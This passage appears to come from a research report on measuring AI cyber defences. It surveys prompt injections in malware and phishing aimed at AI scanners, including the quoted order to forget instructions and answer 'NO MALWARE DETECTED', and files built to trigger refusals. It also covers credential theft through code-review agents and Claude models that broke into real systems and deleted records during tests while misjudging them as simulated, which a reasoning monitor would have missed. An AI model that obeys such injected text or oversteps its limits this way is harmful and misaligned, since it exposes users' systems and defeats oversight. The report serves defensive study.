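The most reliable way to measure how well a defence prevents attacks would be to choose at random which organisations get it first. If 2,000 hospitals want a system and the supplier can connect only 1,000 this year, a random draw is fair and makes the two groups comparable. Researchers would also need to record what happens to hospitals outside the trial, or assign whole regions at random, to see whether criminals had simply moved elsewhere.

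The groups would have to be large because serious break-ins are rare. Suppose 5% of organisations suffer one in a normal year. A trial would need about 900 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2.5%, and about 6,700 to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 4%. A single company could not run such a trial on its own network, though a government or an insurer might be able to.

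Independent investigators would need to look for break-ins in the same way in both groups. Otherwise, a defence that detects intruders well could look harmful, because the organisations that have it would discover more of them. The researchers should decide in advance what counts as a serious break-in and commit to publishing the result whatever it is. They could also stage attacks on both groups to estimate how many intrusions go unnoticed.

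A service that scans software for flaws could randomly choose which projects to scan now and which to scan six months later. For each flaw, it would record when the model found it, when maintainers heard about it, when they released a fix, how quickly users installed the fix and when anyone first saw an attack. With those dates, researchers could finally calculate how many flaws were fixed before an attacker used them.

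Logs from patched machines could add direct evidence that patches stop attacks. If an attacker tries to use a flaw on a server that has the fix, the server may record the failed attempt. Some of these attempts would happen only because the patch had revealed the flaw, so counting them all as benefits would be a mistake. Attempts that began before the fix became public would be much stronger evidence, and a network of decoy servers could help to find them.

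## Reported cases of deceived or harmful defending models

Attackers have been writing messages to defending models since early 2025. In most reported cases, the message failed or its effect is unknown. Most cases with confirmed harm involve models that could do more than give a verdict, such as run commands or publish files.

### Malware with messages for AI analysts

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a half-finished program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a message in the code ordering any model that read it to forget its instructions and answer "NO MALWARE DETECTED". The researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and the attempt failed with both. The program printed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone, so it may have been an experiment,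 but its author's motive is unknown.

Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces the practice to FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top claims that the script only generates prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, at least four other attackers copied the comment word for word into nine scripts of their own.

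Between January 2025 and July 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, where Fetterman works, collected 84 malware samples containing messages aimed at AI models that analyse malware. In tests, the most effective methods changed the result in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time. Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect such messages because they have to be in plain text. Software can find the text, but a false comment about internal testing may look just like an honest one.

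Koi, a security company, found a similar claim in a malicious package on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers install code. The package stole passwords and access keys, and had nearly 17,000 downloads. Koi's scanner caught the claim, and the company says it doesn't know whether it ever fooled another tool. The more serious failure did not involve AI. An open-source security project flagged an earlier version in February 2024, but npm left the package up for nearly two more years while the attacker released updates.

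A more elaborate attempt became public in June 2026. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program for breaking into Macs, which SentinelLABS links to North Korea with high confidence. The program contains 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks and crashes, apparently meant to make a model abandon its analysis. SentinelLABS inferred this purpose from the file and reports no test of whether the messages work. The conventional scanners on VirusTotal didn't detect the program, but they match patterns, so the messages would not have affected them.

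Later accounts can report an attempted deception as a successful one. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, the Gaslight malware manipulates triage models, "causing them to misinterpret or abort analysis" (OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026)). SentinelLABS had shown only that the malware's makers intended this. A count of successful deceptions based on such summaries would be too high.

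### Making the model refuse

Some attackers try to stop the model from giving any verdict. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) examines an npm package from Shai-Hulud, a family of self-spreading malware. A file in the package began with text about classified weapons documents, a subject that AI companies' safeguards are designed to block, and the malicious code came after that text.

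Cohen, who works for the security company JFrog, gave the file to several models in June 2026. Claude refused to analyse it in every setup he tried. Google's Gemini identified the malware when he used the chatbot, but a safeguard blocked the answer when he used the model through its programming interface. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of the Chinese model Qwen also identified the malware. In the blocked cases, Cohen sometimes saw the model begin to describe the suspicious code before the safeguard replaced its answer with a refusal.

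These were JFrog's own tests, and they don't prove that a customer's scanner let the package through. A refusal is only dangerous if the harness treats "no answer" as "nothing found". Cohen recommends sending refused files to another tool or a person, and notes that ordinary checks that don't use a model could have caught this package.

Attackers have also used the method against a real target. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reports that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, put a request for help building a nuclear weapon in a comment in a script used against a target in Ukraine. ESET infers that the group expected an AI system among the target's defences. The comment is good evidence of this, but it doesn't show that any model stopped reading the script. ESET also mentions an npm package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill a model's context window.

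### Phishing emails written for filters

A fake Booking.com invoice sent on 6 September 2025 contained hidden text that told language models to classify it as benign. The email-security company StrongestLayer found the text, according to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*. The text shows that someone tried to deceive AI scanners, but not that any scanner followed the instruction.

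Such direct orders seem to be unusual. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email-security company Sublime, estimate that these make up under 1% of what they see. In May 2026 they described two phishing emails padded with hidden harmless text, one with passages from an Adidas newsletter and the other with part of a romance novel. The senders presumably hoped the extra text would make the email look ordinary. Sublime flagged both, and its AI analyst identified the story as irrelevant. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen cases in one week, but added, "We did not see it work."

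A month later, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) described a more direct attempt, which Sublime also flagged. The sender imitated browser data and an AI assistant's own notes, apparently to draw attention away from a link to a fake login page. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants.

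Attempts to evade email filters are easy to mistake for attacks on AI. Microsoft (2026) searched emails for invisible characters that can hide instructions to a model. Its search rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. Researchers examined a sample and found no hidden instructions. The sender had put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that filters wouldn't recognise the words. Protections that didn't rely on detecting those characters flagged more than 99% of the messages.

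An early version of the rule also matched legitimate emails containing the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, because those emojis use the same characters. The rule was ordinary software, so this wasn't a generative model's mistake. If Microsoft had published the raw count as the number of prompt injections, it would have overstated them by more than a million a day.

### Review and triage tools that held credentials

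Many software projects use AI agents to review proposed code changes or sort bug reports. On a public project, almost anyone can submit text for the agent to read. If the agent can also run commands and access passwords or keys, an outsider may be able to steal them.

The security engineer Aonan Guan demonstrated this in April 2026, with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the same general method worked on three products:

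| Product | What the researchers achieved | Reward | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Ran commands and extracted credentials | $100 | Rated the flaw critical and disabled one tool |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Obtained a full access key | $1,337 | Added warnings to the model's instructions |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Searched for secrets and got past a network firewall | $500 | Called it a known limitation of the design |

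Only the first of these is specifically a security tool. In the attack on it, the agent could publish the stolen credentials as if they were one of its security findings. The Claude and Gemini attacks started automatically when the outsider's text arrived, but someone had to assign the hostile text to Copilot. All three companies confirmed the results, so this is much better evidence than a researcher's unsupported claim. However, the demonstration doesn't show that criminals had used the method.

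Guan says the fixes do not solve the main problem, because the agents still have powerful tools while they read text from strangers. He thinks the attack on Anthropic's product would still work in principle with different wording, although he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that researchers at the Black Hat security conference in August disclosed further flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that could let attackers steal credentials.

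Real misuse had already happened at Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant. In December 2025 the company set up a Claude-based agent to sort bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands. Its permissions looked limited, but it shared temporary storage with the process that published new releases. An outsider who took control of the agent could interfere with that process and steal the publishing credentials.

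The researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. In its *Post-mortem* (2026), Cline admits that it didn't act on the report until he made it public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes, but deleted the wrong npm credential and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The release stayed up for about eight hours.

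Cline's account explains how an attacker could have obtained the credential. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test before he published it, then used the same flaw to steal the project's secrets. Together, the two accounts make this the strongest case in which deceiving a triage model had real consequences, although the model sorted bug reports, not security alerts.

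The damage was small, but the attacker could have distributed malware instead of OpenClaw. Cline calls OpenClaw legitimate and harmless, and found no stolen user data. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes a blog that counted about 4,000 downloads and pointed out that OpenClaw has full access to the computer. One machine can download a package several times, so fewer than 4,000 machines may have been affected.

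Cline has removed its AI triage agents and replaced its long-lived npm credentials. It also now tests whether old credentials have stopped working. Even with a vulnerable model, Cline might have prevented the unauthorised release by responding quickly to Khan's report or deleting the right credential.

### Leaks, wrongful blocking and faulty repairs

Some models have caused harm with no attacker involved. *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers at the company Glow found images from more than 300 organisations that had become public during AI-assisted code reviews. Exposure on this scale is harmful whether or not a criminal copied the images.

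Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a settings file during a routine code review, so it read all the computer's stored settings and leaked live passwords. The article describes this as the agent's own confession, which is weak evidence by itself because a model can misreport what it did. Logs of the files it read and the text it sent would be much better evidence. Neither case involved a dedicated security product, but a model that reviews code for flaws needs similar access.

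The best evidence on wrongful blocking and faulty repairs still comes from tests that counted the errors in guard models' decisions and AI-written patches.

Wrongful blocks rarely become public incidents. A customer whose harmless request is blocked may reword it or give up. If an automatic repair breaks a company's website, the company may restore the old version and report only a technical fault. A shortage of well-known cases is therefore weak evidence that these errors are rare.

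### Models that attacked real systems during tests

The most serious documented harm came from models whose job was to attack rather than defend. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems while Anthropic was testing their hacking ability. Each model had to find a secret on a fictional target's machine. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. They also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products.

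| Model | What it did | How it interpreted the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data from a real company and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
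| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided the internet was a replica, then realised it was real and stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet investigated this in the same depth |

Anthropic's first disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed the first three cases mainly to operational failures. Anthropic later concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the target was real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

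Anthropic established these facts itself, and has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to conduct a separate investigation. Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees the incidents, but it judged its models more harshly in its second account than in its first.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack. That seems reasonable for a model that sorts alerts, but it is less reassuring for an agent that tests a company's defences by breaking into its systems, because that agent is told to attack and has to recognise which systems are off limits.

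Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One kind, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the environment was simulated. Another AI system's error would therefore have misled a defending model without any human attacker. Anthropic's new live monitors, however, caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifiers in a later model would have blocked all three of the main incidents.

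Other laboratories have had similar incidents with different causes. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in a case the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four cases, but tests that need the live internet require other limits.

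### Why the record leaves out unnoticed failures

A well-documented case proves that a failure is possible and shows how it happened. Cline's case shows that a stranger's bug report can lead to an unauthorised software release. Such cases cannot show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar agents read hostile text without incident, or how many were deceived without anyone noticing.

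The second group is harder to count. If hidden text makes a filter classify a phishing email as harmless, the email goes to the inbox and the filter records the dismissal as correct. The security company learns of the mistake only if a recipient reports the email or an investigator later traces a break-in to it. Sublime's observation that the method didn't work is less reassuring than it sounds, because its examples are emails that its product caught.

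Suppose attackers send 1,000 emails with hidden text, and a filter catches 900 of them. Recipients report five of the 100 that get through. The company then knows of 905 attempts, five of them successful, and might put the success rate at about 0.6% when it is actually 10%.

A company can miss cases even when it searches its own records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts and overlooked a set that included the fourth incident. Its second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, and software selected 9.2 million of them for a Claude model to review. The second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. It was unusually thorough, and it found the Mythos 5 case that the other monitor would have missed. Few organisations keep such complete records of what their models read and did.

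Companies also have reasons to keep failures quiet. A bank that admits its AI closed a real alert may worry its customers and help the next attacker. A security company can safely publish an attack that its product caught, and doing so advertises the product. Cline could hardly have hidden its case because the unauthorised release appeared on a public registry.

A security team could reduce this gap by having a different checker examine a random sample of the files and emails its model has passed. It could also plant the published messages in harmless test files, but that would only measure the model's resistance to known tricks.

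### How the cases compare with the experiments

The real attempts fit the laboratory results fairly well. Skynet's blunt command failed, as plain commands mostly did in the experiments. Gaslight's fake system messages resemble the imitated structure that worked well on summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's test. Gaslight is therefore worth testing, although it is designed to stop an analysis rather than change its conclusion.

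Talos's figure of about 35% is also within the wide range from the experiments, but it describes the best methods in one set of tests. It doesn't mean that malware with such a message gets past AI defences a third of the time, because many systems also run conventional scanners, and a model might recognise the rest of the file as malicious.

Attackers have used refusals in ways that some of the experiments did not test. Koide and colleagues counted a refusal as a successful attack, but most of the other studies concentrated on false verdicts and planted commands. Shai-Hulud and GuardBreaker suggest that tests of a defending model should also include files designed to make it refuse.

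The cases involving credentials match Shah's experiment with commands planted in logs, except that his test software intercepted whatever the models tried to run. Cline's agent had no such barrier, and its apparently limited permissions did not protect the release process because the agent and that process shared storage. Testing the model alone would not have revealed the shared storage.
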